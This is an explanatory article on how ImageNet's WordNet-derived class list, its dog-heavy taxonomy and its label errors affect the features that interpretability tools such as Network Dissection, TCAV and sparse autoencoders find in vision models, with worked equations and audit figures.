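# How training label taxonomies shape the concepts interpretability finds in vision models

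## Labels, features and the tools that find them

Interpretability research on vision models studies what happens inside a neural network as it processes an image. A typical result describes one part of the network, such as a neuron that responds to dog heads. Many of the networks studied were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into named classes that cover the world unevenly. The version most researchers use has 1,000 classes. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), more than 100 of these are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person. A dog-head neuron in such a network may therefore show how the network sorts the visual world, or it may mostly reflect what the makers of the dataset chose to photograph and name, and what the researcher chose to test for.

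### WordNet and ImageNet

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database of English. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and connects the synsets through semantic relations (Miller, 1995). "Crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are therefore two synsets, and both are ImageNet classes. The most useful relation is "is a", which arranges the nouns in a tree. For example, a husky is a working dog, which is a dog, a canine, a carnivore and so on up to mammal. A label taxonomy is a list of classes together with the hierarchy that relates them, and ImageNet's is a part of WordNet.

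In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. For each synset, they entered the synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes adding a word from higher in WordNet's hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared the images with the synset's definition and marked whether each one contained the object. The workers could accept or reject the proposed name but were not offered another, which *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists among the problems with how the dataset was created.

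Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. The challenge was a yearly competition, starting in 2010, on a subset of 1,000 classes. The organisers chose classes that are not ancestors of one another in the tree, so "beagle" and "dog" cannot both be classes. Each image has exactly one label. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has not changed since. This fixed version, with 1,281,167 training images, is ImageNet-1k.

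### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier turns an image into one score per class. A function known as softmax then converts the scores $o_1, \dots, o_q$ into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{q} \exp(o_k)}$$

Training compares these probabilities with the label. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \hat{y}_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives that class a probability near 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

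The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. Suppose an image gets scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for these classes. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the image is labeled "chicken", the loss is 0.37; if it is labeled "dog", the loss is 2.30. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the prediction minus the label, which for the chicken label is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A training step therefore raises the chicken score and lowers the other two in proportion to the probabilities they wrongly received. It does this by slightly adjusting the weights throughout the network, using derivatives computed with the chain rule. Training repeats this step many times over the whole dataset.

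Standard training codes each label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the correct class, so every pair of classes is equally far apart, wherever they sit in WordNet's tree. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class. For a photograph of a beagle, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to another breed or to a fire engine. The loss also has no term for what the labels leave out, such as whether the dog is asleep or who is holding the lead. A network may still learn to represent such things if they help predict a class or are correlated with something that does.

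### Units and features

Interpretability researchers study the layers between the image and the scores. In a convolutional network, the standard design for most of the period when ImageNet dominated the field, a layer applies a set of small filters at every position in the image. Each filter's outputs form a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. The whole grid is called a channel, a single position in it is called a neuron, and "unit" can refer to either.

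A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) catalogues the units of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The early layers respond to textures. Units in later layers respond to dogs on leashes, dog snouts, snake heads and turtle shells. Some units respond to more than one kind of object. One responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and the turtle-shell unit also responds to fretted instruments.

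Mixed units are one reason researchers also look for features in combinations of units. If a layer has $m$ units, its response to an image is a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and it can track a property that no single unit tracks cleanly.

### Four tools

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what activates a unit. The method that Olah and colleagues describe starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. The target can be a neuron, a channel, a whole layer or the score of a class. Without constraints, the process produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable, so researchers blur the image along the way, shift and rotate it between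 steps, or restrict the search to images that a second model rates as natural. The more natural the restriction makes the picture, the harder it is to tell which parts of it come from the network under study. The method is useful because it can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose most activating photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, which leaves unclear whether the dog or the ball matters. But a person still has to name what the visualisation shows, and can get the name wrong. One GoogLeNet unit gave a picture that looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures optimised to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with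 a colour and texture close to dog fur.

Network Dissection replaces the person who names the unit with a scoring rule. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a probe dataset, meaning a set of images to show to a network after its training is over. Theirs, Broden, carries labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$ they ran all the images through the network and found the activation level $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image $x$ and kept the regions at or above $T_k$, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region of the image that people labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union:

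$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose that, over all the probe images, a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the outlined dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, and the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, so this unit is a dog detector. If the outlined cats cover 2,000 pixels and share 100 with the mask, the cat score is 100/2,900, or about 0.03, and the unit is not a cat detector. When several concepts exceed the threshold, the unit is named after the one with the highest score. The threshold is fairly low. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% is enough. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the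 networks rank. If "dog" were removed from the concept list, the unit in this example would have no name, although the network would be unchanged. Even with a long list, the best match can differ from the name a person would give. For one unit, the people in the study wrote "windows", while the highest-scoring Broden concept was the texture "chequered".

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, runs the other way, from a concept to the network. In the method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the user collects pictures that show a concept, for example striped things, and a set of random pictures. As few as 30 pictures from a search engine served in some of their experiments. The network processes both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations at a chosen layer. The vector perpendicular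 to the boundary, $v_C$, is the direction for "striped". The next step is to ask whether a class depends on it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's response to image $x$ and $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ as a function of that response, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

which is positive when a small push towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which it is positive. If that holds for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The concept does not have to be among the training labels, and ImageNet indeed has no class for stripes. It does have to occur to the user.

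Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no concept list in advance. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to vision models, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

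$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are what the SAE learns. Its loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, \mathcal{S}(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $\mathcal{S}$, is the sum of the absolute values in $f(x)$, so it is smaller when fewer entries are active. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Stevens and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, and a researcher names the entry by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

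The same equations allow an experiment on the model. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations, change one entry of $f(x)$, decode, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the system. If suppressing an entry for a bird's markings changes the predicted species, the system was using that direction. By contrast, they class TCAV as merely correlational. That seems slightly unfair, since TCAV's derivative measures how the output responds to a change, though only a very small one along a direction the user supplied. The SAE also depends partly on human choices, because it can only learn entries for what occurs in its training images, which in this study included ImageNet-1k.

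### Three points of choice

Three choices determine which concepts an interpreter can find in a network: the training images, the training labels, and the interpreter's own probe images and concept list. The training images limit what the network can learn, and the labels determine which differences between those images affect the loss. The probe images and concept list affect only what the interpreter can say about the network, not the network itself.

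ImageNet's images and labels are hard to separate because each class name was also the search query for its pictures. When the organisers added 90 dog breeds in 2012, they added 90 labels and at least 65,000 photographs of dogs, since each class has at least 732 training images. If a network trained on the new list has more dog units than one trained on the old list, the reason could be the extra labels or the extra photographs. Separating these effects requires an experiment that changes the labels but keeps the photographs. Training on the ImageNet photographs without labels is a partial test, because it removes the names from the loss but still uses pictures that somebody found by searching for those names.

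The following sections state whether each study varies the training images, the training labels or the interpreter's materials. Some studies vary two of these at once, which limits what they can show about either.

### Three claims about one feature

When a tool finds a dog-snout feature in a vision model, the finding may depend on the training images the curators collected, the labels they used, or the images and concepts the interpreter used. The first two could affect whether the model has the feature, while the third could affect whether anyone reports it. These are three different claims, and they need different evidence.

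To claim that a trained model has a snout feature, a researcher needs to show that the unit responds to snouts in photographs that weren't used to find it, and that it doesn't respond to other things that usually appear with snouts, such as fur. The researcher can test the stronger claim that the model also uses the feature by changing the unit's activation and observing the output.

Testing whether the labels caused the snout feature requires comparing the network with another that had the same design and training images but different labels. If the feature forms there too, the original labels were not necessary for it. Examining the finished network alone cannot settle the question, because the claim is about how the feature came to form.

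The claim that a tool could only have reported a particular concept is about the measurement, and it can be tested by keeping the network fixed while changing the probe images or the concept list. For example, a unit that scores as "dog" on a list with no entry for fur may turn out to be a fur unit on a longer list. In that case, the feature was real but mislabeled.

A feature can be real and causally important to a model even if it formed because of how curators chose the training labels. Silencing a dog-snout unit, for example, might ruin a network's ability to tell terriers apart, which would show that the network relies on it. The same unit might never have formed if the organisers of the ImageNet competition had not replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012. Evidence that a model uses a feature therefore doesn't rule out a curator's influence on it.

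Researchers often move between the claims without saying so, partly because the same study can bear on more than one. Bau and colleagues scored units in trained networks, which is evidence about what those networks contain, limited to the concepts in Broden's list. They also hypothesized that the units that emerge represent concepts the training task requires. But one of their main comparisons is between networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on Places, a set of scene photographs with labels such as "kitchen" and "coast", and the two datasets differ in their images as well as their labels.

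## What ImageNet's class list contains and how often its labels are wrong

### Choosing the thousand classes

The organisers of the ImageNet competitions chose the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k in three rounds, one for each competition from 2010 to 2012. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, they drew the 2010 classes at random from the synsets ImageNet then held, and removed by hand any that seemed too obscure. In 2011 they added a task that required programs to draw a box around the object. Classes such as "New Zealand beach" were poorly suited to this task, so they changed 321 classes, dropping ones that were hard to box and adding some for which ImageNet already had boxes. They added the 90 dog breeds in 2012. Of the 1,000 classes, 639 have been on the list since 2010.

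A random draw over synsets gives every dictionary entry the same chance of selection, so a subject with many entries gets many classes. The 2011 changes then favoured things with clear outlines, and the 2012 changes favoured dogs. None of these rounds was designed to match how often people see things or how much things differ in appearance.

### How many of the classes are dogs

Published counts of ImageNet's dog classes include 118, 120 and 126. The right number for breeds is 118, which is how many classes fall under WordNet's synset for the domestic dog. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120, which is also the number of breeds in a side contest that the organisers ran in 2012. The photographs for that contest included three wild relatives (the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog) but left out the dalmatian, which may be how 118 became 120. A count of 126 must include still more wild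 canines, such as wolves, because *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) found only 127 classes for all domestic animals, and these include several cats as well as chickens.

Counts of bird classes differ for a similar reason. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put 59 classes in their bird group. Luccioni and Rolnick count 57 because they exclude domestic animals, which leaves out the cock and the hen.

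If 90 of the 118 dog classes were added in 2012, only about 28 were there before. At the average of 1,281 training photographs per class, the dog classes account for about 151,000 photographs, or 12% of the training set. About three quarters of those photographs are in the classes added in 2012, which came from a single decision to make the competition harder.

### What ImageNet inherited from WordNet

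ImageNet's imbalance between dogs and other animals comes partly from WordNet. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) set out to group ImageNet's classes into broader ones and found that WordNet's "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch. ImageNet-1k has nearly the same ratio, with 118 dog classes and five domestic cat classes.

WordNet groups words by meaning, which need not follow what things look like. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", for example. Some entries have more than one parent, so the hierarchy is not strictly a tree. Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt it by hand, grouping classes by visual likeness and putting "dog" on the same level as "cat". They then showed people photographs from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new photographs into the right one. People did better with the rebuilt groups than with groups taken directly from WordNet.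 The result matters for any study that uses distance in WordNet to measure how similar two classes should look to a network.

Animals make up 398 of the 1,000 classes, and people make up three. Luccioni and Rolnick examined the 269 classes of wild animals that are not extinct. They counted 93 mammal classes and 27 insect classes, although scientists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. Only one of the insect classes, the monarch butterfly, is a single species. The bald eagle is the only one of some sixty eagle species that has its own class. Of the 25 classes that name a single bird species, 60% are birds that live in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species.

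The photographs within a class can be just as unbalanced. All the validation pictures in the class "jay" show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. In five classes of fish, including the tench and the coho salmon, 61.6% of the pictures contain people, often because someone is holding a catch. A network trained on such pictures could lower its loss on "tench" by learning to detect hands, even though the class list has no class for hands.

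### Classes that overlap

The organisers' rule that no class may be an ancestor of another covers only the links that WordNet records, and many overlapping classes have no such link. For example, "tusker" and "African elephant" are separate classes, although most tuskers are African elephants, and so are "meerkat" and "mongoose", although a meerkat is a mongoose. The experts who worked with Luccioni and Rolnick found that 11.9% of the wild-animal classes overlap with another class and 11.5% have unclear definitions.

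Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, looked for overlaps across the whole class list. They clustered the classes on which a strong classifier made many errors, reviewed the clusters by hand, and identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some classes are special cases of others, such as bathtub and tub. Some are parts of others, such as the space bar of a computer keyboard or the wheel of a sports car. Others are near-synonyms, or name things that mostly appear together, such as the sea anemone and the anemone fish.

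A test of whether the overlaps matter in practice used OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. It got 73% of the validation images right in the problematic classes and 87% in the rest. Part of that gap may come from the names themselves, because OpenCLIP can't use them to tell two classes apart when both have the same name.

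The labels affect a network trained on them through the loss. For a photograph labelled "car wheel", cross-entropy penalises any probability the network gives to "sports car", even if the whole car is in view. Telling the two classes apart lowers the loss, and the only available difference may be how the photographer framed the picture.

### Labels from yes-or-no questions

The labelling procedure made these problems worse because the Mechanical Turk workers could only accept or reject the proposed class. The organisers encouraged them to accept pictures that were cluttered or showed several objects, for variety. At least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures from each class, and an algorithm then calculated how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that a picture might need five votes to be labelled "Burmese cat" but far fewer to be labelled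 "cat".

More votes protect against careless workers, but not against a mistake that most workers would make. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of labels that look plausible until you see the alternatives. A feather boa passed as a "quill", and a school bus as a "passenger car". Both "feather boa" and "school bus" are ImageNet classes, but nobody had asked the workers whether those labels fit the images.

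"Tiger cat" shows how far a class can drift. WordNet defines it as "a cat having a striped coat". In everyday English the name also refers to small wild cats of Central and South America, for which WordNet has a separate entry. ImageNet's "tiger cat" photographs include striped domestic cats, some of these wild cats, and tigers. There is also a class for tabby cats, which mostly have stripes. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training photographs of the three related classes:

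| OpenCLIP's prediction | Photographs labelled "tabby" | Photographs labelled "tiger cat" | Photographs labelled "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| Tiger cat | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Tiger | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Another class | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP rarely fails on real tigers, so Kisel and colleagues use the 23.8% as an estimate of how many "tiger cat" photographs show tigers. Those labels are wrong, but the 57.2% are harder to judge because a striped tabby fits both definitions. Either way, a unit that responds strongly to the "tiger cat" photographs may not detect any one kind of animal.

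Most of the "laptop" and "notebook" labels are defensible, and the problem is the distinction itself. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as a small compact portable computer. OpenCLIP classified 35.8% of the training photographs labelled "laptop" as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". For the photographs labelled "notebook", the figures were 17.2% and 65.8%. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" have distinct definitions in WordNet, where a sunglass is a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the photographs in both classes show sunglasses.

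Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each labelled with a different class from its validation copy. They infer that the organisers removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Many of the conflicting labels name classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two similar breeds of dog. In other cases, both labels are correct. Of 331 duplicated training images that they could check, 219 had a correct label if an image may have more than one.

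### How many labels are wrong

Nearly every audit examines the validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 per class. The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, instead checked 1,500 test images and found five errors, or 0.3%. Later audits of the validation set found error rates from about 6% to about 16%. The test set is unlikely to be that much cleaner, because the organisers collected both sets together and split them at random. More likely, they found few errors because they checked only whether each picture plausibly showed the named object. The workers had already answered that question, and it doesn't catch images that another class would fit better.

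In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 images for which a trained network's probabilities pointed to a different class from the label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then saw each image and chose between the original label, the network's suggestion, both, or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label alone, the image counted as an error. That gave 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. This figure leaves out any errors in the other 44,560 images, which nobody checked, but it includes 597 images in which most workers saw both objects, so those labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

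Beyer and colleagues collected proposed labels from a set of models, which they narrowed from 19 to six, and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers saw the image with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe for each label. The resulting dataset, ReaL, has at least one label for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. The original ImageNet label is acceptable for 90.02% of the images that have a ReaL label. If the images with no label also count as errors, the error rate is 15.7%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports the same figure for ReaL.

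ReaL is weak on animals, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. Crowd workers are poor at telling species apart, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth vote for animals. This makes sense if the original label came from an expert website, but it also preserves some of the errors. Luccioni and Rolnick instead hired 20 specialists, all with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals, to judge 13,450 validation images. They resolved ties in favour of the original label and still found 12.3% of the labels wrong, including 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles.

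Many of these errors come from the search terms used to collect the images. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the images in the class show the young of other species. The "leaf beetle" class includes many images of other beetles sitting on leaves. The "goldfinch" class is meant to show a species found in Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. The worst case is the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal animal, with 98% of its images wrong. Most show pet ferrets indoors. Kisel and colleagues had their own expert relabel the same class and also found only one correct image out of 50. The specialists did not examine domestic breeds, so these rates don't apply to the dog classes.

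Vasudevan and colleagues used a subset of 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had allowed several correct labels, and reviewed all 676 images that a large model still appeared to get wrong. A panel of five checked them using example images of each class and web searches. In one case they accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after identifying a bridge in the background and looking up the city's taxis. They concluded that 298 of the 676, or about 44%, were correct predictions, unclear cases or problems with the label. The panel never saw images where the model's prediction matched a wrong label, so this figure is not an error rate for the dataset.

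### Audits that disagree

Kisel and colleagues compared four relabelling studies, including those by Beyer and colleagues and Northcutt and colleagues. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but all the studies that had reviewed an image agreed on its labels for only 33% of the validation set. Some of this disagreement comes from the comparison itself, since Kisel and colleagues accepted decisions in the Northcutt data only when all five workers agreed. They attribute most of the disagreement to the studies interpreting the class definitions differently. When the studies agreed, the original label was correct in nearly 94% of cases.

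The newest full audit therefore began with the definitions. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and gave each of them groups of related classes. The annotators looked through the photographs in a class and wrote a working definition, and sometimes a new name, before labelling individual images. They drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight, and could consult suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 2,763 show one different ImageNet class, 1,387 show several other classes, and 1,886 show no ImageNet class. A third of all images contain more than one class, against 14.9% in ReaL. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to an early version of the instructions, which asked for every visible object.

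The 12% figure depends on how the team defined each class. When the pictures in a class consistently showed something other than what WordNet described, the team preferred to rename the class and keep the pictures. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, for example, but nearly all the photographs show corn in various forms. Those labels are correct if the definition is based on the photographs, but judging all the labels by WordNet's definitions would presumably reveal more errors. An interpretability researcher who names a unit from the official class list may therefore be describing pictures that the network was never trained on.

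The team also acknowledges that its annotators were all European and mostly not experts on species, and that the models' suggestions may have influenced them. Guo compared the finished labels with ReaL and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. After setting aside unsure cases, Guo puts the error rate at 11.1% under the new labels. The audits differ less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. If 11.1% are wrong under the new labels, 15.7% are wrong under ReaL, and the two differ on 14%, then only about 6% of images have a label that is wrong under both.

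All these numbers describe the validation set, but a network learns its features from the training set. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, and the two sets do not always match. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" are mainly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, whereas all 50 validation images show kayaks. The evidence on errors in the training labels is only indirect. Beyer and colleagues trained a strong model on nine tenths of the training set, had it classify the remaining tenth, and repeated this for every tenth. The predictions matched about 90% of the labels. No person checked the other 10%, which will include the model's mistakes as well as wrong labels.

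### From the labels to the network

The training loss rewards a network for predicting the given label, even when that label is wrong or arbitrary. Networks trained on these labels follow them closely in some places and depart from them in others, so the labels alone don't establish what a network learned.

Guo looked at the 1,892 validation images that 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers all get wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% have a wrong label. For 71%, at least one of the classifiers names something in the picture. The classifiers recognised objects that the validation labels left out, even though their own training labels were made in the same way.

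Beyer and colleagues found the opposite in classes where several labels are correct. More than three quarters of the "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that recognised every object and picked one of the correct names at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. A strong network trained only on ImageNet matched it 71% of the time. The network must have learned some cue to which object was the search term, but its accuracy doesn't show what the cue was.

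Networks trained with the same class list and labels can also differ from one another. Northcutt and colleagues compared models on the images whose labels they had corrected, and found that larger networks such as NASNet reproduce the original errors more than smaller ones such as ResNet-18. An audit of the dataset would not reveal this difference. The features inside the networks can differ too. One network might form a single unit for striped fur from the "tiger cat" photographs, while another might form separate units for tabbies and tigers that both raise the "tiger cat" score. The labels are compatible with either, so finding out which happened requires looking at the units.

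## Theory: why labels decide which features are worth learning

### How much loss a distinction saves

Since labels affect a network only through the loss, one way to predict what it will learn is to calculate how much each distinction would lower the loss. Take a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, of which 120 are breeds of dog. A network that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of 1/1,000, so its cross-entropy loss on every image is ln 1,000, or about 6.91 nats (the nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). Suppose the network then learns to recognise dogs perfectly but cannot tell the breeds apart. The best it can do with a photograph of a dog is to give each breed a probability of 1/120, and its loss on that photograph is

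$$-\ln \frac{1}{120} = \ln 120 \approx 4.79 \text{ nats}$$

Dogs make up 12% of the images, so this adds 0.12 × 4.79, or about 0.57 nats, to the average loss over the whole dataset, and only features that tell breeds apart can remove it.

If 60 of the 120 breeds have upright ears and 60 have hanging ears, a network that detects the difference halves the number of candidates and reduces its loss on each dog photograph by ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Seven well-chosen features of this kind could distinguish all 120 breeds.

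If we merge the breeds into one class, "dog", and keep every photograph, the network in the example gives the merged class a probability of 1, so its loss on dogs and the gradient of that loss are both zero. Learning about ears would no longer lower the loss, unless it helped to separate dogs from something else, such as huskies from wolves.

For any group of $g$ classes out of $C$ equal ones, the average loss from failing to tell them apart is

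$$\frac{g}{C} \ln g$$

The first factor is the group's share of the photographs, and the second comes from the labels. Merging the group's classes into one leaves the first factor unchanged but reduces the second to ln 1, which is zero. For ImageNet's three classes of people, the formula gives about 0.003 nats, less than a hundredth of the figure for dogs. For the 28 or so dog classes in the competition before 2012, it gives about 0.09 nats. The 90 breeds added in 2012 therefore raised the incentive to tell dogs apart about sixfold.

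This calculation shows how much a distinction is worth, but not when the network learns it. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) followed several networks through training on ImageNet and converted each predicted class into a broader WordNet category. Accuracy on the broad categories came close to its final level in the early epochs (passes through the training images), well before accuracy on the 1,000 classes did. Accuracy on random groups of classes, matched in size to the WordNet categories, did not have this early lead. Malashin and colleagues suggest that classes in the same category share features, so the neurons that detect them are active more often and train faster. All these networks were trained with all 1,000 class labels, so the result doesn't show whether breed features would form without breed labels.

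### A model with common and rare features

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to try to explain why networks first trained on fine labels often do better on coarser tasks. They had already found this effect with the full ImageNet.

Their model, which they call "hierarchical multi-view", has two broad classes. Call them dogs (+) and cats (−). Dogs have $k_+$ breeds and cats have $k_-$. An image is a set of patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Every feature is a fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. All dogs share a common feature $v_+$, and each breed $c$ also has its own feature $v_{+,c}$. A patch in a dog image takes one of three forms:

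$$x_p = \alpha_p v_+ + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \alpha_p v_{+,c} + \zeta_p, \qquad x_p = \zeta_p$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is a number close to 1 and $\zeta_p$ is random noise, so the patch shows the common feature, the breed's feature or nothing. An easy image has about as many common-feature patches as breed-feature patches, in random positions, with noise everywhere else. A hard image has no common-feature patches, and it contains faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of strong noise as distractions. For example, a close-up of a cat's fur is a hard image because it doesn't show the shape of the ears.

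The network has a single layer of convolutional filters, and the score for class $c$ is the sum of that class's filter responses over all patches:

$$F_c(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_{c,r}, x_p \rangle + b_{c,r}\big)$$

Training adjusts the filters $w_{c,r}$ by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using easy images only.

At random initialization, a few filters happen to respond to each feature, and the network responds about equally to common and breed features. Suppose the labels are only "dog" and "cat". Every dog image contains the common feature, but only one in $k_+$ contains the feature of any given breed. Each image strengthens the filters for the features in it, so the common-feature filters grow about $k_+$ times as fast as the filters for any one breed, or about 120 times as fast if there are 120 breeds. As the network assigns more probability to the correct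 labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks and growth almost stops. By then, the response to the common feature is of order $\log d$, while the response to a breed feature is at most of order $\log(d)/k_+$, which is negligible if there are many breeds.

If the labels are breeds, each breed has its own score and filters. Among photographs of beagles, the beagle feature appears as often as the dog feature, so the filters for both grow at about the same rate.

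Hong and colleagues prove two results from this, which hold with high probability for large $d$. A network trained on coarse labels makes almost no errors on new easy images, but its error rate on hard images stays above a fixed positive level for as long as training could practically run. A network trained on fine labels makes almost no errors on either kind. It answers "dog or cat" by comparing its highest dog-breed score with its highest cat-breed score. So coarse labels teach only the common features well, while fine labels also teach the rare ones. The first result requires the number of subclasses to be at least on the order of a power of $\log d$, and the second requires it to be at most $d^{0.4}$.

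Real datasets break most of the model's assumptions. The model has no label errors, whereas ImageNet has many. Its features match the label hierarchy exactly, with one feature for each class at each level. In ImageNet, "laptop" and "notebook" may have no distinguishing feature, and WordNet's "coverings", which include umbrellas and roofs, may have no shared one. The model's features are also uncorrelated, unlike real ones. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes zero correlation as an intuition pushed to an extreme. Training only on easy images also exaggerates the effect, which the 2024 paper acknowledges. Because the network has only one trained layer, it cannot build a breed feature out of simpler parts.

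If the model is roughly right, merging ImageNet's dog breed labels should weaken detectors for single breeds but not detectors for features most dogs share. For example, the network might lose a unit for one breed's markings but keep a unit for dog snouts.

But fine labels do not always help. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to separate two broad classes, using either the broad labels or finer ones. They found that the effect of fine labels depended on boundary redundancy, their term for how many of the boundaries between fine classes are unnecessary for the broad task. To separate animals from vehicles, a network doesn't need to separate cats from dogs, so redundancy is high. If one broad class contains cats and trucks and the other contains dogs and cars, the boundary between cats and dogs matters under either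 set of labels, so redundancy is low. Fine labels never improved accuracy on their high-redundancy task but consistently improved it on their low-redundancy task.

This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' result, because redundancy is high in their model too: one common feature separates the two classes, and fine labels still help. Network size may explain the difference. The theorem assumes a wide network, whereas the networks in this comparison had one hidden layer of 30 neurons. Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels helped more when a network had many parameters per training image. The theorem also predicts a benefit only on hard images, which may be too rare to change average accuracy much.

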